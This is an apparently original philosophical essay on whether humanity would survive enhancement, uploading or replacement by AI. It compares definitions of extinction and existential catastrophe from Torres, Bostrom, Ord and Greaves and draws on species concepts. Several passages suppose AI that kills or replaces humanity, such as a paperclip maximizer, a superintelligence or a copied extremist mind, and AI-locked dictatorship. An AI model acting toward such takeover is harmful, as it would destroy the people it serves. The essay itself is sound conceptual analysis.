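# Whether humanity would survive AI, enhancement and life through technology, and what it would mean to preserve it

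## What is being asked when people ask whether humanity will survive?

Philosophers and researchers of catastrophic risk study human survival, and in recent years it has also become part of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the writing on survival concerns disasters that would kill everybody, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. But technologies may also one day remake the human body, copy a mind or build a new kind of mind. Something might then outlive us or develop from us, and people might disagree about whether it was still humanity.

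In a *New York Times* interview published in late June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, about people in AI who hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. Douthat said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", and then "Well, I don't know." When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel replied, "There's so many questions implicit in this." Douthat then asked him directly whether the human race should survive. Thiel said yes, added that he would also "like us to radically solve these problems", and spoke of his hope that technology would overcome death. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, quotes the exchange and concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are "sick of the human species". That may be true, but a pause is weak evidence of what someone thinks,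 and Thiel was right that the question contains several others.

### Four things that can happen

Humanity can die out. It can change into something else, with each stage growing out of the one before. Something that was never human can replace it. Or it can continue, with people whose biology is just like ours, but lose whatever mattered about it.

These outcomes can overlap. If machines replace humanity entirely, humans have also died out, and writers on extinction distinguish several senses of the word, including some in which humanity can go extinct by changing. Thiel's yes presumably excludes a world in which everyone dies and leaves no successors. He doesn't say how much change he would accept, but someone who wants to abolish death would probably accept a lot.

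People who talk about the future of AI often don't distinguish between humanity changing and humanity being replaced. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Nation, quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". Altman thought humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with the machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to a larger one.) His word "descendants" covers both machines that replace us and humans changed by merging with them, but a reader who would welcome one of these outcomes might well be horrified by the other.

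### The vocabulary

*Homo sapiens* is the species to which all living humans belong. "Humanity" is harder to define, because people who ask whether it will survive use the word to mean the species, a lineage, a set of abilities or a community.

Enhancement is the use of technology to improve a person's capacities beyond what health or normal functioning requires, as when an athlete takes a drug for extra endurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) notes that no technology is an enhancement in itself. Ankle surgery is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. Some technologies are both treatment and enhancement. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, count the COVID-19 vaccines as "therapeutic enhancements" because they protect health by giving people an immunity that is not part of the normal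 human condition.

A transhuman is a being partly changed by enhancement, somewhere between present humans and posthumans. The nearest example today may be a paralysed patient who controls a tablet computer or a wheelchair by thought, through a device that reads brain signals. The device's purpose is medical, but Erler and Müller observe that it gives the patient a power no unaided person has. It is unclear whether this makes the patient a transhuman. *What is Transhumanism?*, a long FAQ from Humanity+, the main organisation of the movement that favours radical enhancement, treats the term as too vague to settle whether people with modern medicine and computers already qualify.

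"Posthuman" causes more trouble. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He names three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention as well as the ability to appreciate such things as music and humour;
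- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

On this definition, a person with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for three hundred years would be posthuman, because one such capacity is enough. No such person exists, and Humanity+ says that humans currently have no way to become posthuman. Healthy centenarians come about as close as anyone does, and a posthuman of this kind would have to stay healthy for much longer. People disagree about where enhancement ends and posthumanity begins, and Bostrom has some sympathy with the view that the word "posthuman" confuses more than it clarifies. Part of the confusion comes from a school of philosophers who use the word for a new way of understanding ourselves. Rueda (2022) reports in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* that, on their usage, "we are already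 posthuman".

Humanity+ also confuses the question by allowing that posthumans "could be completely synthetic artificial intelligences". That puts a woman who has extended her life and memory beyond any human limit in the same class as a program that engineers wrote from scratch. It makes sense to ask whether the woman is still herself after the change, but not whether the program is, because it was never human. The two need separate names. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or used to be one, and an AI successor is an artificial system that was never human and takes humanity's place.

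There are no AI successors to humanity, and the nearest thing to one is the use of AI for schoolwork. The Nation cites a study in which more than half of teenagers used AI to complete schoolwork, and says that six in ten teachers give grading tasks to AI. These figures are rough and come from an article arguing a case. But when a student and a teacher both use AI this way, a machine grades an essay that a machine wrote, and a small human activity continues with almost no human involvement.

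An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's workings. The nearest thing to one so far is a simulated fruit fly, and it is doubtful that it qualifies. On 8 March 2026 Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that his San Francisco company, Eon Systems, had taken a fruit fly's connectome (the map of the connections between its brain cells), added a simple model of how a cell fires, and used the result to steer a simulated body. He claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Other scientists soon objected. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's brain to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination by computerised trial and error until it walked like a fly. Eon had used the same kind of training to join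 its own parts. Since this training can produce a fly's walk from the wrong brain, the walk is poor evidence of a fly's mind. Eon's head of engineering conceded to The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Technological mediation, finally, is the way devices and software stand between people and their work, knowledge and relationships, and shape them. For example, few people can still recite their friends' phone numbers, because their phones store them. Unlike enhancement, mediation need not increase a person's own abilities. In an example that Erler and Müller discuss, a calculator gives us the right answer, but on the usual view it doesn't make us better at arithmetic. The philosophers who developed the idea of mediation claim more than that we rely on our tools. As FutureLearn, an online course provider, summarizes their view, technologies help shape the kind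 of human beings we become and the meaning we find in the world.

### Six test cases

When people talk about survival in general terms, they can shift from one meaning of "humanity" to another without noticing. These six fixed cases, none of which is a forecast, make that harder.

1. *Dying out.* Every human being dies. Nothing follows them.
2. *Edited descendants.* Parents alter the genes that they pass on, and over many generations the changes add up. In the end their descendants could no longer have children with the humans of today.
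3. *Uploads.* Everyone moves to a computer. They give up their bodies, and no biological humans remain.
4. *AI successors.* The last humans die peacefully and without children. Conscious machines with a culture of their own continue after them.
5. *Dependent humans.* Billions of people live on, biologically the same as people now. Without machines they cannot reason, make things or govern.
6. *Mixed world.* Most people have enhanced themselves far beyond present humans. An unenhanced minority lives beside them, under their protection.

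Edited descendants takes its dividing line between humans and posthumans from biology. Definitions of a species differ, but Rueda finds that they generally share three elements: common ancestry, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. He treats the two groups as separate once a human and a posthuman could no longer produce viable offspring. This marker is only a convenience, since some biologists give more weight to a creature's place in its environment. It also fits awkwardly here, because Rueda has in mind couples with one partner from each population, both alive at the same time. If everyone's genes changed together, there would be no unedited humans left to form such couples. Each generation could have children with the one before it, and a reproductive barrier would form between us and our descendants without any couple encountering it.

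### Facts, words and values

Suppose two friends, Ines and Tom, read a complete history of Edited descendants and accept all of it: which genes changed and when, how the descendants live, and what they remember of us. Ines concludes that humanity died out, while Tom concludes that it survived rather well. More detail would not change either one's mind, because they already agree about what happened.

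One way to find out what Ines and Tom disagree about is to have them argue without the word "humanity". Ines then has to say that *Homo sapiens*, defined by the ability to interbreed, no longer exists, and Tom agrees. Tom says that an unbroken chain of parents and children runs from us to the descendants, and Ines agrees. If they have nothing left to argue about, their dispute was about a word, as often happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a biological use of "human", for members of the species, from a moral use, for beings who have rights and duties and deserve respect. It traces many apparent disagreements about enhancement to people who mix the two.

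But Ines may still say that the end of the species was a terrible loss, however happy the descendants are, while Tom holds that the family line was the thing worth keeping and that it is safe. This disagreement is about values, so it would remain even if they agreed on how to use the word "humanity". It probably also explains why they define the word differently, since people tend to choose a definition that covers what they would hate to lose.

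Ines and Tom have no facts to dispute because their story supplies them all, but real arguments include many factual disputes. Bostrom sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels, and three of them are empirical: that nobody can make posthumans, that the attempt would cost too much or be too risky, and that the results would be bad for society, for instance through conflict between posthumans and everyone else. Evidence could in principle settle these. The other two concern values. One is that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones. The other is that even if posthuman lives were as good or better, it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create such beings. Bostrom's scheme has no level for disagreements about words, since he defines "posthuman" at the start. People rarely do this in public argument, and a speaker can move from a claim about fertility to a claim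 about worth in one sentence.

The mixture varies from case to case. AI successors stipulates that the machines are conscious, but outside the case that is a large, open question of fact. The Nation reports that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. One person might reject this because she doubts that the machines would be conscious. Another might accept that they would be conscious and still reject it because they would not be us. Better evidence about machine consciousness could change the first person's mind but would not change the second's.

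In the Dependent humans scenario, *Homo sapiens* is alive in its billions, so anyone who says that humanity has ended must be using the word to mean human abilities or people's say over their own lives. People can disagree about whether that is a misuse of the word or the only use that matters. In the Mixed world scenario, the species exists for as long as the minority does. That may satisfy someone who cares about the species, but someone who cares about who runs the world may point out that the old kind of human now lives only because others allow it.

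Uploads fits this sorting badly. Two people could agree on every physical detail of the scan and the computers, yet one could say that everyone moved and the other that everyone died and left copies behind. No instrument could settle this disagreement, though it looks like a grave one about fact, and the copies would all report that they had arrived safely. Some philosophers hold that there is a further truth, beyond the physical facts, about whether a person has survived. Others hold that once the physical facts are settled, all that remains is how we choose to talk and what we choose to care about. Even describing the case as "everyone moves to a computer" favors one answer, because it assumes that somebody makes the trip.

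## Does becoming posthuman count as going extinct?

Ines would call the outcome of Edited descendants an extinction, and Tom would not. Each could find support among researchers who write about extinction, because they use the word in several senses and some have also widened the meaning of "humanity".

### Six senses of extinction

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres writes that humanity could undergo at least six types of extinction: demographic, phyletic, terminal, final, normative and premature.

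Demographic extinction is the simplest. The number of living humans falls to zero, for however long, and whatever else is around afterwards.

Phyletic extinction happens when a species ends by changing into another one. It doesn't require anyone to die early or the population to shrink. The case of edited descendants is an artificial version of this. Some writers, such as Mantella (2026) in *La dictadura del futuro*, an essay on Torres's book about human extinction, use "phyletic" more loosely. He applies it to the end of the species by any route, including minds turned into software and an AI that outlives us as a "spiritual heir". The narrow meaning is more useful because the next term covers the rest.

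Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears and never comes back. If someone rebuilt the species from stored DNA a thousand years after the last human died, the extinction would have been demographic but not terminal.

Final extinction is terminal extinction with no successors. Torres likens terminal extinction to the fate of the dinosaurs and the dodo. Of the two, only the dodo left no successors, since birds descend from dinosaurs. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, even a machine that kills every human to turn the atoms in our bodies into paperclips. That machine would have caused a terminal extinction but not a final one, because it would still exist.

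Most people would find this little consolation, which is why the typology needs normative extinction, in which humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have. The paperclip machine is one example. Torres also describes a population that writes poetry, runs experiments and goes to bars as we do but has no conscious experience. Anyone who thinks that nothing has value without consciousness will find that world no better than an empty one. But Torres's definition doesn't specify the missing attribute, and different people will choose consciousness, moral status or something else. Two people who agree on every fact about the successors can therefore disagree about whether a normative extinction has happened.

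Whether an extinction is premature depends on what someone thinks humanity had left to do or enjoy.

Only some of these senses add a condition to the one before. Final extinction is a special case of terminal extinction, but an event can't be both final and normative extinction, because normative extinction requires successors and final extinction rules them out.

### Bostrom and Ord on "humanity"

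Researchers who study the worst things that could happen to us mostly write about "existential catastrophe", which includes extinction and other disasters of similar size. Bostrom's definition, which is probably the most cited, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and does not mention *Homo sapiens*. Under it, an existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of that life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop in a desirable way.

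Bostrom left the species out deliberately. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes him explaining that we have no reason to think the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". If we evolved, or altered ourselves as in Edited descendants, until we could no longer have children with today's humans, he thinks this need not be a catastrophe in any sense.

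In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that if we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons, the word "humanity" should include them. In the passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord says he put humanity in the definition because, as far as we know, only humans have this ability. If we failed, he writes, the "capacity to push towards what is best" would vanish from the world.

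The two wordings give different answers in some cases. Suppose all humans die and, millions of years later, another intelligent species evolves on Earth. That species seems to fit Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", although he has written that it would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Ord's wording excludes it because we would not have given rise to it. Convergence Analysis prefers the phrase humanity "or its descendants" for this reason. The word "intelligent" is also vague. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) asks what we should say if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are surely intelligent to some degree, so Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived. Bostrom would have to rely on the second half of his definition and argue that the potential of that life had not survived.

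### Greaves's candidates

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves raises two objections to defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, the definition many people would give. First, humanity will eventually go extinct whatever we do, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. Extinction at that point would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so the definition should cover only premature extinction. Second, the definition considers only the survival of *Homo sapiens*. If our species evolved into something else, or if enhanced posthumans or AI replaced it, Greaves thinks this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors were intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad), the two properties she thinks make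 humans special.

Greaves defines the catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. Defining it as the end of such life on Earth would be too broad, because an empty Earth would be no catastrophe if it became uninhabitable after everyone had moved to pleasant settlements on other planets. The definition specifies life that originated on Earth because a thriving alien civilisation far away would not make up for our disappearance.

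This is the best definition she can find in terms of extinction, but it is still too narrow. A nuclear war might leave a few people scraping a living forever, never rebuilding advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently. Extreme climate change might greatly reduce the number of people Earth can support without hastening extinction. Researchers worry about these cases for much the same reasons that they worry about extinction, even though people survive in all of them.

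Greaves therefore tries defining an existential catastrophe in terms of value, as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. As a counterexample, suppose I help somebody across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a descendant of one of those children sets up a permanent dictatorship. On this definition, my helping was an existential catastrophe. She finds that "arguably a little strange" rather than absurd, since nobody would conclude that we should stop helping people across roads.

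The strangeness goes away if the definition uses expected value, the average value of all the possible futures weighted by how probable each of them is. Nobody could have foreseen where the road-crossing would lead, so it did not lower the expected value of the future. One version of the idea compares what we expect now with what we would expect on learning that some event C had happened. Let X be the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

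E(now) − E(given C) > α × [E(now) − E(given X)]

where E is the expected value and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%. Suppose we give extinction a value of 0 and the future as we now expect it a value of 100. An event that lowered the expectation to 5 would be an existential catastrophe on either setting of α. An event that lowered it to 40 would be one at 50% but not at 90%.

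This version fails in a case that Greaves calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship has taken over the world, and only its inner circle knows that AI has made it impossible to overthrow. When the public finds out, expectations collapse, so this version counts the discovery as a catastrophe, although the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Greaves fixes this by asking what the event would bring about, rather than what we would believe on learning of it (an operation called counterfactual imaging). Finding out about a lock-in doesn't cause it, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe, but the takeover still does.

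She considers an alternative that uses the real chances of a good future, which change over time and don't depend on what anyone believes. But physics, biology and political science may each give a different chance, and it is unclear which to use. She leans slightly towards using the probabilities that our evidence supports.

Greaves then turns to definitions like Bostrom's and Ord's, which rest on lost potential. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed no potential, since the best future could still happen. If it means how well things would go if humanity always acted for the best, a dictatorship doesn't count as a loss of potential either, because people acting for the best would not keep one going. The only reading she finds workable equates potential with expected value. She also requires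 the loss to be permanent, to exclude a bizarre case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century and everything then returns to normal. She ends up defining an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future.

"Humanity" in that definition still means intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. At the first step she dropped the requirement that this life belong to the human species, and none of the later counterexamples gave her a reason to restore it.

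### The six cases

In the table below, the first four columns show whether each kind of extinction has happened, and the last three show whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe. Where a case doesn't specify how well its inhabitants live, the answers are for a version in which they live well.

| Case | Terminal | Final | Phyletic | Normative | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
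| Dying out | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edited descendants | Yes | No | Yes | Depends | No | No | No |
| Uploads | Yes | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| AI successors | Yes | No | No | Depends | No | Depends | No |
| Dependent humans | No | No | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Mixed world | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

*Dying out* is the case everybody has in mind, and it is fairly easy to classify. The only reason it isn't a normative extinction is that there are no successors to lack anything. The "Yes" under Greaves depends on her explicit assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers deny this, for instance because they think people who never exist lose nothing, and she would need a different benchmark for them.

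The columns differ most clearly for *Edited descendants*. The extinction is terminal because, by the interbreeding test, *Homo sapiens* has gone for good, and it is phyletic because it happened by gradual change. It is not final, because the descendants exist. Whether it is normative depends on what they have lost and whether it mattered. Someone who thinks a proper human life must include ageing might call the extinction normative if the editing had abolished ageing. The outcome is not a catastrophe under any of the three existential-risk definitions, since the descendants are intelligent, can feel, and can presumably tell right from wrong.

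*Uploads* is a terminal extinction, since no biological humans remain. It isn't phyletic in the narrow sense, because humans didn't gradually become software over generations. The other answers depend mostly on whether the uploads are conscious. If they aren't, many people would call the outcome a normative extinction. Greaves would normally have to call it a catastrophe, although she allows an exception for unconscious machines that go on to create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind. Unconscious uploads might still count as intelligent life under the first half of Bostrom's definition, so the answer would depend on what "desirable" means in the second half. Ord's answer depends on whether the uploads are moral agents, and philosophers could disagree about whether a being without experiences can be one.

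The machines in *AI successors* are conscious by stipulation, so only someone who requires more than consciousness might see a normative extinction. Ord's and Greaves's accounts can disagree here. If the machines are happy and clever but cannot respond to moral reasons, they meet Greaves's requirement that there be beings whose lives go well. On Ord's account, they would not belong to "humanity" even in his wide sense, and the capacity he most wanted to keep would have been lost when the last human died.

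*Dependent humans* reverses the pattern of Edited descendants. Humanity hasn't gone extinct in any of the four senses, yet all three researchers could call the outcome a catastrophe. If the billions of people stay comfortable for a very long time, the expected value of the future may be high and Greaves may see nothing terribly wrong, though she leaves room for losses of value other than welfare. Ord's emphasis on beings who can "examine the world and decide to do what is best" suggests a harsher judgment on people who can't reason unaided, at least if they could never learn to do so again. Bostrom's answer again depends on what counts as desirable. The "No" under normative extinction follows Torres's wording, which requires successors. Mantella defines the term more broadly, as the end of whichever properties we think matter. He gives the example of the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in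 which *Homo sapiens* survives but "humanity" is lost. By his definition, Dependent humans could be a normative extinction too.

In *Mixed world*, the answer to every question is no. The minority keeps the species alive, so terminal extinction has not occurred. A new kind of being has split off from the old one, but the old one has not changed into it. The minority also still has whatever the enhanced majority may lack.

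### Torres's charge

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many AI scientists signed it. News outlets took "extinction" to mean the extinction of the human species, but Torres replied that some of the notable signatories meant something else.

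Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the very long-run future is a key moral priority). According to Torres, people with this worldview care about final and normative extinction but do not ultimately care about terminal extinction. They would consider it a success if good enough successors replaced *Homo sapiens*. People could therefore use "preventing human extinction" as a slogan even if their plans have no place for humans. Torres does not say that every signatory of such statements thinks this way, but advises anyone who values the species to read them with caution.

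Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that a superintelligent AI would be intelligent and would come from Earth. If Bostrom's phrase defines humanity, an AI that killed all eight billion of us would itself be humanity, and no human extinction would have taken place. Greaves and her fellow philosopher William MacAskill have used "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they are of another species or are not biological. By that definition too, there would be no human extinction if the AI counted as our descendant and had comparable moral status. So when two people both want to avoid human extinction, one may be working to bring about what the other wants to prevent.

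An earlier example from Torres is harder for Bostrom because it meets neither half of his definition. In the 2015 article, somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist, which copies itself, becomes superintelligent and exterminates humanity. The copies then settle the galaxy, develop advanced technology and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, at least by transhumanist standards, fulfilled its potential, so under the definition the murder of every human is not an existential catastrophe. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction and notes that Bostrom treats such an event as something we must prevent. Bostrom can say that it would be an atrocity whether or not it fits the definition, but it would be odd if the field's main term for the worst disasters did not apply to the violent death of every human being.

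The evidence that anyone is passing off a plan to end the species as a plan to save humanity is more mixed. Torres quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century", and the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that we should "engineer our extinction" to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. Neither hides his view, and Shiller even uses "extinction" in its everyday sense. Ord and Bostrom do use the wide definitions, but they explain them in print, and Greaves spends much of a section on them. Saying that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe is also different from saying that it should happen. Torres concedes that posthumans might live alongside what some in these circles call "legacy humans", perhaps keeping us in pens like sheep or in their homes like dogs.

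Still, Torres has found a passage in which Bostrom goes beyond indifference, writing that permanently ruling out any transformative change in human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". So keeping *Homo sapiens* exactly as it is for ever, which is what many people would mean by saving humanity, might be one of the disasters that the field exists to prevent. Readers would not guess this from the one-sentence public statement of May 2023, which does not specify whose extinction it is about.

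### The case of ordinary evolution

The usual reply to Torres is that a definition tied to one species gives absurd results over long periods, because species keep evolving. Suppose that over millions of years natural selection turns us into a new species that is wiser, healthier, more intelligent and more altruistic. If the end of *Homo sapiens* is by definition an existential catastrophe, this change would be one, even though it harmed nobody and left our descendants better off.

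The example comes from Torres, who in 2015 named the improved species *Gedanken experimentus* and called the difficulty the Problem of Good Extinction. Torres was then criticizing definitions that equate existential risk with the end of the species, and thought Bostrom's definition handled this case correctly. Greaves makes essentially the same objection to "extinction of the human species."

I think the reply shows that "the species ended" is a bad definition of *catastrophe*, but not that it is a bad definition of *extinction*. A palaeontologist can say that an ancient species of horse went extinct by evolving into a later one without thinking that anything went wrong. Similarly, we could say that our evolution into *Gedanken experimentus* was a phyletic and terminal extinction, and that it was good. The reply also concerns slow change that nobody planned, whereas in the scenario that worries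 Torres, engineers produce a new species within a generation or two and the remaining members of the old one die out. Someone could accept the evolution of *Gedanken experimentus* and still object to Torres's scenario.

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves are right that a term for the worst possible outcomes should follow what matters, and that belonging to a species may not be what matters. Mantella, who has little sympathy with longtermism, agrees, and suspects that most people in the West would happily leave the species if they could keep the ability to feel, think, speak and judge. Torres is right that most people who hear "human extinction" think of *Homo sapiens* disappearing. Neither Mantella nor Torres cites a survey, but their guesses are compatible, because people can use a word for one thing and care more about another.

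Torres can't object that the wide definitions are illegitimate, though. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers use "humanity" in many ways with no clear agreement on its meaning, and quotes Torres as saying that "humanity" and "extinction" have many "equally legitimate" definitions. Torres's complaint has to be about using one definition with an audience that will assume another. People can easily fix this by saying whether they mean the end of the species or the loss of everything valuable that might descend from us, even if the result is less stirring.

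To solve both problems, Torres tentatively proposed in 2015 that the group at risk be defined as either the present population or any future population "that we care about". Becoming *Gedanken experimentus* would then not be a catastrophe, because we would be glad to become it, but being wiped out by the extremist's copies would be, because we would not want that. But the definition works only if "we" care about the same things. Ines cares about the species and Tom cares about the family line, so both could accept the definition and still disagree about Edited descendants.

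## What has to last for humanity to last?

Ines wants the species to last, and Tom wants the family line to last. Someone else might not mind losing either, as long as there were still beings who could reason, tell jokes and write music. A fourth person might say that humanity is more like a very large, old community, which lasts only while people know something of those who came before them. At present these four things go together, so nobody has to choose between them, but in the test cases some could last without the others.

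### Two ways to define a species

Biologists define species in several ways, so defining humanity as *Homo sapiens* does not give a single scientific answer. *Species Concepts in Modern Literature*, a catalogue from the US National Center for Science Education, includes two definitions that give different results for the test cases.

The biologists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr formulated the interbreeding concept of species in the 1930s and 1940s. It defines a species as a group of populations that breed with one another and not with other such groups. The barrier has to lie in the organisms themselves, so a mountain range between two herds doesn't make them separate species. Horses and donkeys mate, but they are separate species because their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile.

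Under the lineage concept, a species is a stretch of the family tree that begins when one population splits from another and ends when that population splits again or dies out. In the strict version in the catalogue, the ancestral species goes extinct at the split, however little its members have changed.

According to the interbreeding concept, *Homo sapiens* no longer exists by the end of *Edited descendants*. According to the lineage concept, the descendants are still *Homo sapiens* because no population ever split off, so Ines has lost nothing. The verdicts are reversed in *Mixed world* if we add that the enhancements are heritable and that the enhanced majority can no longer have children with the unenhanced minority. On the interbreeding concept, the minority still belong to *Homo sapiens* because they breed among themselves as people always have. On the strict lineage concept, the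 old species ended at the split, and the minority belong to a new one although nothing about them has changed.

Biologists and philosophers also disagree about whether only one of these definitions can be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on species calls those who think so monists, while pluralists hold that several definitions are equally correct. If the pluralists are right, "Did *Homo sapiens* survive?" may have two correct answers, and anyone who wants the species to last has to say which definition they mean.

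### Hull and Machery on human nature

Few people love humanity because it can't interbreed with other species. Those who love it tend to assume that a species has a nature: a set of traits that all its members have, that nothing else has, and that makes each member what it is. Philosophers call this an essence. Gold's essence, for example, is its atomic structure. The idea that species have essences goes back to Aristotle, and it made sense while people believed that God had created each species separately. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in "On Human Nature" (1986) that it makes no sense after Darwin.

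Hull's argument starts from variation. Even if every human alive had some inherited trait, mutation, the reshuffling of genes in reproduction, or chance could make it disappear, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. People also grow up in different conditions, so an ability that nearly everyone could develop will fail to develop in some. Many of the traits that all humans do share also occur in other animals. A trait might happen to belong to all the members of a species and to nothing else, but Hull thought this would be rare, temporary and accidental. The trait would not be what made them members, because a child born to human parents would still be human without it.

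A looser test would count anything as human if it had enough of the traits on a list, say seven out of ten. Hull objected that biologists had tried sorting organisms by clusters of traits and found indefinitely many ways to divide them.

If Hull is right, we cannot learn from biology which traits have to last. A population of *Homo sapiens* could lose speech and reason and still be *Homo sapiens*, and a machine would not belong to the species even if it had every human trait. Anyone who thinks that speech or reason must survive needs an argument from outside biology.

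Hull's view is influential but not settled. Devitt (2023) argues that species do have essences, partly historical and partly intrinsic to the organisms. According to a review of *What's Left of Human Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner holds that ancestry now decides who is human, but that its priority is a contingent fact about the history of biology and could change. Even if Devitt is right that some intrinsic trait helps make us human, it would not follow that the trait is worth keeping.

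In *A Plea for Human Nature*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2008) accepts Hull's case against essences but thinks we can keep the concept of human nature. He defines it as the set of traits that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. His examples include walking on two legs, care of children by both parents, fright at an unexpected noise, and the capacity to speak. He compares describing human nature to writing an entry in a birdwatchers' field guide, which gives the typical features of a robin without implying that a one-legged robin isn't a robin.

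To count, a trait must have an evolutionary history as well as being common. Shame qualifies because it is probably a modified form of an emotion that the last common ancestors of humans and the great apes had. The belief that water is wet doesn't qualify, even though nearly everyone holds it, because each of us learns it from experience.

Machery considers the complaint that his notion is human nature in name only. It doesn't define humans, set them apart from other animals or show what a normal human is like, which is what people wanted the idea for. He replies that it still serves some of the traditional idea's purposes. To call a trait part of human nature is to claim that evolution explains why it is common, and to deny that upbringing and culture alone explain it.

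Under Machery's notion, we could therefore say that gene editing had changed human nature, and check whether that was true. The notion doesn't imply that a person without one of the traits is less human, or that removing the trait from everybody would be wrong. Machery says explicitly that human nature can change and that there is nothing wrong with lacking any part of it. If parents edited the fright at unexpected noises out of every child, human nature would lose a trait, but we would still have to ask whether anyone was worse off. Much of what people most fear losing isn't part of human nature in this sense. People learn law, mathematics and written music from one another, even if evolution gave us the capacities behind them.

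### A line of descent

Tom thinks humanity lasts in *Edited descendants* because the people at the end are our distant descendants, whatever traits they have.

But descent alone is too broad a criterion. One of Bostrom's disaster scenarios is a future in which humans evolve to be extremely numerous and unintelligent, and they would be our descendants as much as anyone. Our line of descent also extends into the past, with no obvious point where humanity begins. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that we may be unsure whether Neanderthals or australopithecines count as human, and that it is even harder to decide who would count in the far future.

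A natural fix is to require the right kind of descent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli uses a property called H, which a being has if it is *Homo sapiens* or some other biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. An example would be successors who have become a new species but still speak some of our languages, enjoy most of our culture and improve on our technology. But Sauchelli allows "properly related" to cover language, tool use and the ability to carry on our culture as well as ancestry, so this version of the descent answer draws heavily on the other answers. H also excludes uploads, which are not biological organisms, so it won't suit anyone who expects to survive uploading.

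Mogensen suggests a restriction that doesn't depend on resemblance. We might count future beings as human if we could endorse the steps that led from us to them, especially the changes in their values. Descendants could then become very strange, provided that they "become alien for the right reasons". They would still count as human if each generation had revised its values because it found good reasons to, but not if a government had edited obedience into every child. Two populations could therefore be exactly alike in body and mind, yet only one of them be human, because of how each came about.

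### Generations that know nothing of each other

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we should sustain humanity because it is valuable for its own sake. He also asks what its survival would consist in. He imagines humans who live in separate generations, one after another, with each starting from scratch and not knowing that any came before it. The species survives, Frick writes, "but a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

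The case is useful because it removes shared history but leaves much else in place. These people are *Homo sapiens* by either concept, each generation descends from the one before, and they are as clever as we are. But one generation might invent writing and prove Pythagoras's theorem, and the next would have to do both again. Frick doesn't go on to define humanity, and "a lot" is a weaker claim than saying that humanity has ended.

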